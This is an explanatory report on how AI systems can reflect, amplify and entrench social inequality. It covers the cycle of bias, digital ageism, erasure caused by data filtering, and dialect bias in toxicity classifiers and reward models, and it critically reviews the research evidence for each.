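# How AI systems can reflect, amplify and reinforce social inequality

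## What is the vicious cycle of bias, and what harms does it involve?

The vicious cycle of bias is a proposed explanation of how artificial intelligence (AI) can perpetuate social inequality. AI systems learn from records produced by an unequal society, and their output reflects some of that inequality. The output influences people's beliefs and the decisions of employers, lenders and public agencies. These beliefs and decisions produce new records, which developers use to build later systems. If enough of the original bias survives each cycle, it can persist or grow without anyone intending it.

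Training data are the examples, such as text, photographs or past decisions, from which software extracts statistical patterns. The stored result is called the model. Output is whatever the model returns when someone uses it, such as a paragraph, a picture, a score or a ranking.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) traces most of the cycle for beliefs about women's ages at work. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. But in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women look younger than men, most of all in occupations with high status and pay. Nine language models built from internet text carry the same association between women and youth. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for made-up applicants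 in 54 occupations, and the women's résumés came out 1.6 years younger than the men's, with about 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

People are the next part of the cycle. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who searched Google for a picture of an occupation and found one of a woman estimated the average age of people in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than did those who found one of a man. Other participants, who had searched only for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, preferred younger hires for the occupations they associated with women.

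The last step of the cycle is conjecture. Recruiters who act on such scores and hunches would hire young women into junior posts and older men into senior ones, later staff photographs and career profiles would show that pattern, and the next model would learn from them. Guilbeault and colleagues did not follow any hire into a later dataset. The beliefs they measured came from Google's pictures, and ChatGPT played no part in that experiment, so even the measured part of the cycle combines separate findings.

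### The harms

Societal bias is the prejudice and unequal treatment of groups that exist in a society's attitudes, practices and institutions, apart from any AI system. One example is ageism, which *Digital Ageism* (Chu, Nyrup and colleagues, 2022) describes as including prejudiced attitudes towards older people, discriminatory practices, and the policies that foster both. The paper places AI within a wider "cycle of injustice" in which technological, individual and social biases reinforce one another.

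A model that carries societal bias into its output can cause two kinds of harm, allocative and representational. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction in 2017, and Crawford presented it that year in a conference keynote, "The Trouble with Bias". Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of some resource or opportunity, such as jobs, credit or care. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers' prospects, and it systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which cut their access to support programmes (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). Representational harm comes from how output portrays a group, or from leaving the group out altogether. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns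 mostly men. Such results can affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor, and through that the standing of women, even though they deny nobody a job.

In the résumé experiment, writing the woman as younger and less experienced is a representational harm. Scoring an older man above a woman of the same age becomes an allocative harm once an employer uses the score.

Three forms of representational harm matter most here. Disparagement is output that presents a group as inferior, contemptible or less worthy. It need not be a slur. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) includes a sample sentence that only implies contempt, remarking that a social group "are not that successful, are they?" Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language), distinguish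 disparagement from stereotyping. An insult like "worst kind of people" can be aimed at any group, whereas a stereotype depends on an association that people in a given culture already know.

Stereotyping attributes fixed, overgeneralised traits or roles to members of a group. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 650,000 short stories that 23 recent language models wrote in ten languages. Each request specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers counted which other traits the models chose. In 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters worked in finance at least twice as often as characters in general. Such a stereotype is visible only across many stories, which may be why older tests miss it. Leading models score almost perfectly on multiple-choice bias tests (one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus got 99.7% on a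 well-known one), yet every model in the study produced at least 20 associations that a panel of British raters judged harmful.

Erasure is the absence or under-recognition of a group, its language or its experience. It is the hardest of these harms to establish, because leaving something out is erasure only if it should have been included. A translation that leaves out a person's nationality erases nothing if the original never gave it. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) therefore require anyone alleging erasure to describe a better output and name the unjust pattern it would reproduce less. One of their examples is blocklists, which stop a system from using certain words. Blocklists are meant to prevent harmful speech, such as disparagement, but they can cause erasure by also preventing speech about race.

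One set of images can both erase and stereotype a group. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) records what the image generator Midjourney produced when given only the names of 67 occupations. Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of them. Official US figures give the share of women for eight of those 11, and in seven of those eight, it is above the 47.1% that women make up of all employed people. Women in the other 56 occupations do not appear, which is erasure, and the women who do appear mostly hold jobs that people already think of as women's, which is stereotyping. Dev and colleagues describe a cycle in which a lack of variety in how a group appears feeds the stereotype, and the stereotype further reduces that variety.

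### Reflecting, amplifying, entrenching

Writers on this subject often conflate three different claims. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns of biases "inclined to gradually increase and thereby perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) comes close to making this effect true by definition by stating that representational harms "entrench and exacerbate social stereotypes". Representational harms may do so, but that has to be shown with evidence, and counting pictures can't show it.

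A model reflects bias when its output is about as skewed as a baseline, and amplifies bias when its output is more skewed. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) gives an example of each by comparing images from two generators with Finnish employment statistics. For occupations with a fairly even balance of women and men, 48.4% of Ideogram's images showed women, compared with 3.2% of DALL·E 3's. Even for occupations where women hold more than 90% of the jobs, fewer than half of DALL·E 3's images showed a woman.

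A claim that an AI system amplifies bias means little unless it states what the system is being compared with. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Women are 48% of scientists in US labour statistics but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images. That is below even their share of physicists (about 20%), so the gap can't be explained just by the models depicting physicists when prompted for scientists. The 48% also includes fields with many more women, such as psychology (about 75%). The comparison doesn't show where the extra skew came from, because its baseline is the workforce and not the training data. Online pictures already misrepresent the workforce, as the case of women's ages showed, so a model could copy its training data faithfully and still seem to amplify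 bias when compared with labour statistics.

Another question is whether AI output should reflect actual gender proportions, show an even split, or deliberately over-represent the scarcer gender. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) showed 719 Americans pictures of ten chief executives, nurses or thieves, with anywhere from zero to ten women. Most people preferred proportions close to their own estimates of the real ones. This standard is less secure than it sounds because it depends on what people believe, and if pictures change those beliefs, they change the standard as well.

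A model's use entrenches bias when it preserves, among people and institutions, a bias that would otherwise have weakened. Showing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, so examining the model's output is not enough. The bias does not have to grow. Suppose a firm's managers are slowly losing their prejudice against older applicants, and the firm installs a screening model built from ten years of their past decisions. Even if the model reflects those decisions perfectly, it will keep making them after the managers would have stopped. A model can also greatly amplify bias without entrenching it, if no one sees or uses its output.

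Entrenchment happens through a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which understand non-native speakers less well. Some of those speakers stop using them, so the recordings collected for retraining come even more heavily from native speakers. A vicious cycle is a feedback loop that maintains or increases a group's disadvantage. Not every feedback loop is vicious. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommendation system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, then corrected the error almost completely as clicks came in.

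### A toy model of the loop

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show how a loop can hold bias in place without making it explode. It is an illustration only, and its numbers are invented. Let b(t) be the amount of bias in society in round t, where a round is one full trip from records to model to people and back to records. Then

b(t+1) = s + g·b(t)

Here s is the bias that enters each round from all other sources, and g is the share of the present bias that comes back through the loop. If b stops changing at some level, that level must satisfy b = s + g·b, which gives b = s/(1−g). For any g from zero up to but not including 1, the bias settles there, wherever it began. With s = 3 and no bias at the start, the rounds go like this:

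| Share returning (g) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.0 | settles at 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 19.5 | settles at 30 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 30 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 3 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 47.8 | grows without limit, ever faster |

Without the loop, the bias would be 3 in every row. At g = 0.9, the loop accounts for 27 of the final 30 units, even though the bias eventually levels off. After three rounds, the bias has reached 8.1 in the loop that will level off and 9.9 in the one that never will, so an observer could not tell from a few years of rising figures which loop was at work.

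Now suppose a society at its settled level removes every other source of bias, so that s drops to zero. After seven rounds, bias falls from 6 units to about 0.05 if g = 0.5, but only from 30 units to about 14 if g = 0.9. In the second case, the loop is still entrenching bias even though the total is falling.

The equation reduces many groups and many kinds of harm to one number. It also holds s and g fixed, even though developers retrain their models, people complain, and courts and legislatures intervene. It can represent a loop that corrects bias only if g can be negative. It also sets no limit on bias, although a group's share of jobs cannot fall below zero. Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of saturation can stabilise a loop that would otherwise keep growing. In another of their simulations, users of a platform who received no recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced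 them tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, then levelled off.

### The links

Whether the real g is close to 0.9 or close to zero depends on the strengths of the links in the circle, multiplied together. If a model enlarges a bias by half, and the people who use it take on a fifth of what they see, that route returns 0.3 of the original bias, well short of runaway growth. If they take on none of it, that route returns nothing, however biased the model is.

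The cycle depends first on whether bias in the records used to train a model appears in its output, and whether it is larger or smaller there. Bias can then feed back in at least two ways. It can pass from the model to people, but only if those who see biased output change their beliefs or choices and the change lasts after they stop using the system. It can also pass into later data when the model's text and images are used to train new models, possibly without anyone having believed them.

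In the last step of the cycle, decisions shape the records. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, an employer learns how well people work only if it hired them, and a police force mostly records crime in the places it patrols. The system's own decisions therefore determine what evidence is later available to check it.

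## How does the cycle work in the case of older people?

Chu and colleagues took the phrase "cycle of injustice" from earlier work on race and gender. *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a research agenda for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, used it in a short case study. A diagram in the study connects the technology industry, the systems it builds, society at large, and the stories people tell about AI. The industry lacks diversity and trains its systems on data that contain old prejudices, so the systems are biased and make existing injustices worse when they are used. For instance, a system that advises on parole may learn from racially biased records and keep people of colour in prison longer. Such injustices affect who shapes the public image of AI, in which the inventor is a man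 and the digital assistant a woman. That image may discourage women from applying to the industry, or may make firms less likely to hire them, so the industry continues to lack diversity.

The case study contains no measurements. Whittlestone and colleagues put it in a chapter about evidence that was still missing, where they warned that debate over AI ethics relied on individual cases and hypothetical scenarios that might not be typical. Older people appear mainly in passing, as one of several groups that might be vulnerable.

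In January 2022 Charlene Chu, a nursing researcher at the University of Toronto, and nine co-authors adapted the cycle to age. One of them, the philosopher Rune Nyrup, had worked on the earlier report. The adapted cycle has four elements: representation, design, technology and allocation.

### The steps of the cycle

The cycle starts with representation. Many people picture older people as frail and hopeless with technology. In the design step, designers who share this picture make products without asking older people what they want or watching them try a prototype. In the next step, which Chu and colleagues call technology, most of the products that companies make for older people are for managing illness. These products collect data about people who are ill, so the datasets that developers later use contain few healthy older people. The last step, allocation, concerns who benefits. A healthy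 75-year-old who wants to play a game or learn Italian finds little designed for her, and has less reason to go online at all. This widens the digital divide, the gap between people who have and use digital technology and people who do not.

Technology for older people can reinforce the stereotype in two ways. If most of it deals with illness, the public can easily conclude that older people are mostly ill. It can also change how older people see themselves. *Ageism and Artificial Intelligence* (Chu, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) describes how people faced with technology built on wrong assumptions about them may come to believe the stereotype, lose confidence and use technology less. Developers then see few older customers and have less reason to design for them.

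The cycle also contains a smaller loop that could run without any prejudice. Suppose a firm's managers have stopped thinking of older people as ill. The firm's data still come from the monitoring devices it sold last year, so another monitoring device is the easiest thing to build next. Chu and colleagues write more generally that skewed datasets give developers an incentive to keep concentrating on health care. If they are right, changing designers' attitudes would not be enough to stop the cycle.

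### The evidence for each step

There is good reason to think that designers leave older people out. Researchers on ageing have called them "invisible users". Studies of smartphones commonly omit older people, and those that include them often use a single category such as "50+", which puts a 52-year-old and an 80-year-old in the same group. Since 1990, the psychologist Neil Charness and his co-authors have described how older people are badly served by products designed without regard for the normal effects of age on perception, thinking and movement. This helps explain why older people are less likely to adopt such products.

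It is harder to say whether stereotypes cause the exclusion of older people. Chu and colleagues also mention obstacles such as lack of time, training and research funding, and they do not try to separate these from prejudice.

The claim that technology for older people centres on illness is weaker. Chu and colleagues write that a "disproportionate amount" of it targets health care, but they give no count, and "disproportionate" needs a baseline, as "amplified" does. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (van Kolfschooten, 2023) points out that older people are the main users of health care, so even a company with no prejudice would make more health products for people of 80 than for people of 30. Chu and colleagues don't estimate how many more would be reasonable.

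Chu and colleagues have no direct evidence that those products reinforce the stereotype. They write that the pattern "could easily reinforce" the impression of decline, which is a fair guess. It would not be hard to test. A researcher could show some people a catalogue of fall alarms and heart monitors, show others a catalogue of games and cameras for the same customers, and ask both groups what older people are like. Chu and colleagues do cite support for a related claim, that older people who believe negative stereotypes about old age can do worse at tasks such as remembering. But that is only weak evidence that the stereotypes would also lead them to give up on a phone.

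Most of the measurements concern data and models. *AI ageism* (Stypinska, 2022) lists the upper age limits of several photograph collections that researchers use to train face-analysis software. FG-NET, which has only 82 people, stops at 69, the Tufts database at 70 and MORPH at 77, although UTKFace goes up to 116. Performance also tends to fall with age. Software that estimates age from photographs did poorly on people over 60, and race and gender compounded the problem, so it worked badly for older women of colour. These collections show that older people are scarce in some data. They contain general photographs of faces rather than records from health products, so they do not show that healthy older people are scarcer than ill ones.

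The best-known measurement concerns sentiment analysis tools, which score text as positive or negative and which companies use to go through product reviews. In 2018 Mark Díaz and colleagues tested 15 of these tools on sentences that differed only in their age adjectives. Chu and colleagues report that a sentence with "young" was 66% more likely to score as positive than the same sentence with "old". Díaz and colleagues also examined word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. In these embeddings, "youth" was associated with words like "courageous", and "old" with "stubborn" and "obstinate".

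A company that relies on these tools could underrate a product just because its reviewers mention being old. Stypinska adds that a pollster could wrongly find negative attitudes to Medicare and Social Security, American programmes that people associate with old age. This is solid evidence that prejudice in everyday language gets into software, but it concerns a different link in the cycle from the one about missing healthy people. It also predates today's chatbots, whose age bias can go in the opposite direction, as ChatGPT's did in the résumé experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues.

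On the digital divide, Chu and colleagues cite a survey of 17 European countries, published in 2018, in which 52% of people aged 65 and over did not use the internet, rising to 92% among those aged 80 to 84. In Toronto, 30% of residents aged 60 and over had no device for getting online. Van Kolfschooten cites more recent figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2022, 35.55% of people aged 65 to 74 said they had never used the internet, compared with 10.37% of everyone over 16. The lower figure for older people does not necessarily show an improvement on 52%, because it leaves out everyone over 74, the people least likely to be online, and counts only those who have never used the internet.

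The gap is real, but its causes are less clear. Chu and colleagues list physical disability and lack of confidence among the things that keep older people offline. A shortage of appealing products may well be another. The cycle depends on this shortage keeping at least some older people offline, but we can't tell from counts of non-users how much it contributes.

Chu and colleagues also searched a collection of AI ethics guidelines kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Of 146 documents, 34 (23.3%) mentioned ageism, 53 times in all. Nineteen just listed "age" among protected characteristics, and only 12 gave more context, often a sentence or two at most. (The paper prints 54.7% beside the 19, but 19 of 34 is 56%. One of the numbers may be a slip, since 54.7% would be 29 of the 53 mentions.) This neglect of age suggests that few guideline writers were trying to interrupt the cycle, but it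 doesn't show that the cycle operates, because guideline writers are not a step in it. Chu and colleagues give no matching count for race or gender, so it is unclear how much worse age fares.

Some age discrimination in technology can occur without this cycle. In 2017, AI-driven hiring platforms, including Jobr, came under investigation because they did not let applicants select a graduation year or first job before 1980. Anyone who had started work at 18 in 1979 would have been about 56 in 2017. This is a serious allocative harm, but a developer can write a menu that stops at 1980 without using any training data.

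### What "biased data" leaves out

In *Digital Ageism, Algorithmic Bias and Feminist Critical Theory*, Nyrup, Chu and Falco draw on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Sally Haslanger to connect both the technical limitations of AI and the shortage of older people on design teams to structural inequality that reinforces itself. If the problem lay only in the data, the obvious response would be to collect more photographs of old faces.

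In Young's account of structural injustice, many ordinary actions combine to put a group of people at risk, even if nobody breaks a rule or wishes them ill. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother. A developer buys her building, and she can't afford a decent flat near her work. She buys a car so that she can live further out, but then can't raise the deposit on the flat she has chosen. She faces homelessness even though the landlords and agents she deals with all behave normally. Exclusion by age can happen in much the same way, without anyone thinking badly of older people. For example, a researcher who needs people to test a product by Friday advertises online, where older people are scarce, and an engineer trains a model on the dataset that everyone else in the field uses.

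Haslanger's work helps explain how such a structure keeps itself going. In her account, social practices combine schemas, or shared ways of thinking, with resources, which include the things people make and use. Each shapes the other. If people think of computers as belonging to the young, engineers test them on the young, and the type may come out small. When an older man squints at the screen and gives up, his trouble seems to confirm the belief that shaped the device, and everyone, including him, concludes that old people are no good with computers.

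This is roughly what Nyrup and colleagues mean when they call society and technology co-constitutive. Each helps to make the other what it is, so whether someone is "bad with technology" depends partly on the technology. Gallistl, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-gerontechnology*, similarly write that digital infrastructures shape both how people experience ageing and what ageing is. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (2025) presents the more familiar view that AI technologies are not inherently biased and instead reflect and perpetuate society's prejudices. The co-constitutive view differs in treating technology as a source of those prejudices as well as a means of passing them on.

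The company Yoti sells software that estimates people's ages from their faces. According to Stypinska, the software's training data covered people aged 13 to 60, and its estimated errors were largest for those aged 50 to 60. The company suggested in a white paper that older faces are harder to judge because they have had longer exposure to "unpredictable environmental factors". That may well be true, but estimates also tend to get worse near the edge of the age range a model was trained on, and Yoti chose that range. Anyone who accepts only the company's explanation will mistake a limit of the dataset for a property of older faces.

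A weakness of this kind of structural account is that almost any finding can fit it. Its defenders can attribute older people's low use of technology to the digital divide and their heavy use of health technology to the stereotype. They need to name a result that would count against the account, such as stereotypes that stay the same after the products have changed.

### Two related accounts

Stypinska is also dissatisfied with "bias" as the main term. She argues that it comes from computer science and risks reducing social inequality to a technical fault. (*Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, among others, goes further and says that the term hides questions of power.) Stypinska prefers "AI ageism", her term for practices and ideologies in the field of AI that exclude, discriminate against or neglect older people. She distinguishes five forms.

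| Level | Form of ageism | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Age bias in algorithms and datasets | Commercial systems for recognising emotions in faces did best on people aged 19–31 and worst on those aged 61–80 |
| Personal | Stereotypes and prejudices among people who work on AI | British technology workers said they first experienced ageism at 29 on average, compared with 41 in the wider workforce |
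| Discourse | Absence or clichéd treatment of old age in debates about AI | The search of ethics guidelines by Chu and colleagues |
| Group | Discriminatory effects of automated decisions | Employers could aim Facebook job advertisements at chosen age groups |
| User | Exclusion of older people as users of AI products | In Norway, 74% of people aged 70 and over had no awareness of algorithms, compared with 15% of those in their thirties |

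Stypinska lists places to look and does not claim that they form a cycle. She says that the connections between the forms are based on analysis so far and that researchers still need to test how strong they are.

Stypinska mainly adds the industry's workforce to the model of Chu and colleagues. The workforce was prominent in the diagram by Whittlestone and colleagues, but the version for older people only mentions that younger people dominate design. In a survey of American technology workers, 76% said that ageism existed in the industry worldwide, and a quarter of those in their early thirties already saw their age as a barrier to getting a new job. But the people who feel this prejudice are decades younger than the users in question. Stypinska plausibly suggests that the industry's cult of youth affects how its engineers think and solve problems, but a survey of staff can't establish that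 they build worse products for people of 75.

Van Kolfschooten follows medical devices that use AI from data through modelling to use in the clinic. Stereotypes can lead researchers to leave older people out of clinical trials. Datasets then contain too few older people, devices work less well for them, and the poor results eventually reinforce the stereotypes. She calls this the "AI cycle of health inequity", where inequity means group differences in health that society could have avoided.

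Bias can also enter after the data stage. A developer might use a patient's age as a stand-in for her willingness to have breast cancer surgery. Health professionals have made similar mistakes. In several studies, they were less likely to recommend surgery, the standard treatment, to older patients than to younger ones who were otherwise identical. Software trained on such recommendations could learn to repeat them. Even if an AI device works well, a doctor might not offer it to a patient of 80 because he assumes the patient couldn't manage the technology, and testing the software wouldn't detect this.

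Regulators may also miss some of the technical problems. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate a device for its intended patients, but it separates them only into broad groups such as adults, children and infants. Good average results for adults can therefore hide poor results for the very old.

The two cycles differ over who is missing from the data. Chu and colleagues say healthy older people are missing, because products made for older people record illness. Van Kolfschooten says older patients are missing, because clinical trials often exclude them, so a model may never learn that some diseases produce unusual symptoms in old age. Both could be right about different datasets. Records of what people do online probably lack frail people too, since disability is one of the barriers to getting online. A dataset could therefore include the right number of people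 over 70 and still misrepresent them by leaving out those who are healthy or those who are frail.

The last step in Van Kolfschooten's cycle, where poor results lead back to stereotypes, is as speculative as the matching step in the other model. A doctor whose device keeps failing on older patients might just as easily blame the device as come to believe the stereotypes.

### Does rising use of technology weaken the cycle?

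There is little research on the whole cycle. Chu, Leslie and colleagues searched several databases for "artificial intelligence" together with "ageism" and screened the first 200 results in each, but found nothing relevant that explicitly discussed both. They widened their terms, and by November 2021 the search returned 7,595 records, most of which were almost certainly not about ageism. In *Examining the technology-mediated cycles of injustice that contribute to digital ageism* (June 2022), Chu, Nyrup and colleagues added an analysis of seven common collections of face images. They presented the analysis, which showed disparities for older adults, as evidence for one element of the cycle.

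A later scoping review by the same group, *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning* (Chu, Donato-Woodger and colleagues, 2024), covers remedies. A scoping review maps what others have published, so it cannot show that one step of the cycle causes the next. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same products and people for years and see whether designers' beliefs predict who later tests their products, and whether those products then change what the public believes.

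The growth of internet use among older people is a rough substitute for such a study. Chu and colleagues note that more older people are using technology and that the COVID-19 pandemic accelerated this change. Van Kolfschooten cites Eurostat figures that show the increase for one activity, looking for health information online. In 2015, 24.5% of people aged 65 to 74 had done this in the previous three months. By 2022, the share was 36.16%, a rise of nearly half.

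Age also differs from race in that the group's membership keeps changing, which should help weaken the cycle. People who turn 70 in 2045 will have had the internet for most of their adult lives, so they will leave more data and companies will have more reason to want them as customers. In the toy model, g should fall because less of the disadvantage would return through the digital divide. If stereotypes and illness-centred products persist anyway, the digital divide was probably not sustaining them.

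The cycle may weaken slowly, or only in part. One reason is that models learn from old records. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of an algorithm trained on the 2015 figures, which would underestimate how many older people now look up their symptoms. The divide can also shift from using the internet to understanding how it works. Someone may use the internet every day without knowing that an algorithm chooses what she sees, and the Norwegian figures suggest that this ignorance rises steeply with age. Finally, fingerprints fade with age, which makes them harder for scanners to recognise, and this will also happen to people who grew up with smartphones.

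As more older people go online, those who remain offline can end up worse off. A bank has a reason to keep its branches open while half of its older customers avoid its website, but it may close them once only a tenth do, which leaves those customers at a greater disadvantage than before. In Spain, more than 600,000 people signed Carlos San Juan's petition, "I may be old, but I'm not an idiot", against banks' exclusion of older people as services went digital.

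## How do models come to disparage groups or leave them out?

What a language model writes about a group depends on who has written about that group, which pages a developer collects, which of those the developer deletes, and how paid raters judge examples of text. People who stay offline write nothing for the model to learn from, and much of what other people write never reaches it. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) note in *The Gold in Bias* that biased output often comes from the cumulative effect of decisions at different stages of development.

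### What reaches the training data

Much of what researchers know about these early stages comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of 365 million web documents that Google used to train its T5 language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what C4 contained and what its makers had removed. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India and Nigeria have two of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were about 340 hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria. These figures could exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server abroad, but that is very unlikely to explain all of it.

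The pages also express attitudes towards groups. Dodge and colleagues gave a model built on T5 nearly 300,000 questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The questions gave no basis for choosing, but the model tended to link Jewish people with good traits and Arabs with bad ones. In C4, the web text used to train T5, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. The gap disappeared in C4's articles from Al Jazeera, so a developer's choice of sources may matter a good deal. But the similarity between C4 and the model's answers is only a correlation, and someone would have to train a second model on different text to show that the text caused the answers.

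Developers filter the pages they collect, and C4's developers deleted every document that contained any word from a public list of obscenities and slurs. The list was first made to stop a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. A model trained without slurs is less likely to write them, but a word list can't distinguish an insult from a gay man's account of hearing it, or from a Black writer's friendly use of a slur that Black people have reclaimed. The filter also removes pages about medicine and law. Dodge and colleagues sampled the deleted documents and found that only about 31% fell into groups of largely sexual documents.

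C4 shows how much such blocklists can erase. Using software that guesses a document's dialect from its vocabulary, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It removed an estimated 32% of documents in English associated with Hispanic writers and 6.2% of those in English associated with White writers. The blocklist was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the deleted documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some on same-sex marriage, though most of the sample was the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

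The 42% figure also needs some caution, because the dialect software makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read C4 documents that the software had picked out. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents it had labelled with the highest confidence, compared with 44.7% of those it had labelled with low confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Pages of rap titles are also quite likely to contain a banned word, so part of the 42% was probably not everyday speech.

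African American English would be scarce in C4 even without the blocklist, which reduces its share of documents from 0.11% to 0.07%. Deas and colleagues found similarly small shares across the 12 collections they examined. Newer filters mostly replace the word list with a model that scores each page for quality or toxicity, and 13 of the 16 they tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English. But most of these filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than tweets or lyrics, and few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

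Some of the text left after filtering imitates the group. The three readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have been written by a human, and others came from company accounts that used the style to sell things. The readers judged that 24.5% of the texts left after filtering reinforced stereotypes. The share was higher before filtering, so the blocklist helped somewhat. However, the readers' agreement about which texts were stereotyped was no better than chance.

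### How raters' judgements get in

Models that score toxicity learn from people's labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used sets of tweets, about 125,000 in total, that online workers had labelled as hateful, offensive, abusive or harmless. In both sets, tweets in African American English were more likely to have a toxic label. Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, rated "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, although speakers of the dialect hear no insult in the second sentence.

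Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. One of them flagged 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless tweets in White-aligned English. The workers had labeled all of these tweets harmless, so the classifier was flagging tweets that the people it learned from had passed. It also wrongly labeled 3.8% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 0.8% of those in African American English, but these error rates are much smaller.

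Ignorance explains part of this. When new workers judged tweets in African American English without any background information, they said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure was 33.1% among workers whose instructions pointed out the dialect, though Sap and colleagues admit that some people may have changed their answers to avoid looking prejudiced. Prejudice seems to explain another part. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier that learns from such raters makes both mistakes, letting through insults aimed at Black people and blocking Black people's own posts.

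A classifier can also learn to treat a group's name as abusive even when its raters labeled the examples correctly. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes earlier work in which a model learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse because the word appeared mostly in insults in its training data. If a developer then uses that model to filter web pages for another model's training data, it may remove a gay couple's wedding blog.

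Human judgements enter again after the model has learned from web text. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on questions and answers that software had converted into African American English. All 17 predicted people's preferences less accurately than they did on the original text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave away the number. After the software removed the "is" and the possessive ending, the reward model scored the answer with the number higher.

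All 17 reward models also gave the converted answers lower scores than the originals. This may reflect prejudice against African American English, but it may also reflect clumsy conversion, since speakers of the dialect had rated part of the conversion software at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. These results don't establish whether the models are prejudiced against the dialect either, because the texts were scored without a preceding question, which is not how reward models are normally used.

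The reward models also tended to favour answers in mainstream English when the question was in African American English. Replies in the dialect would not necessarily be better, so this may not be erasure. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A system may need to understand a dialect well without replying in it.

### Open and covert disparagement

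Disparagement is open when the output names the group, and covert when it disparages people based on a cue such as dialect without naming the group. Later training should be better at removing open disparagement than covert, because developers can find it by searching for the group's name and human raters mark it down.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this by adapting the "matched guise" experiment from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a tweet in African American English or standard American English and measured which adjectives each model was likely to use for the writer. They used 2,019 tweets with translations, so that each pair had the same meaning, and also unpaired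 tweets, because people who speak different dialects often talk about different things.

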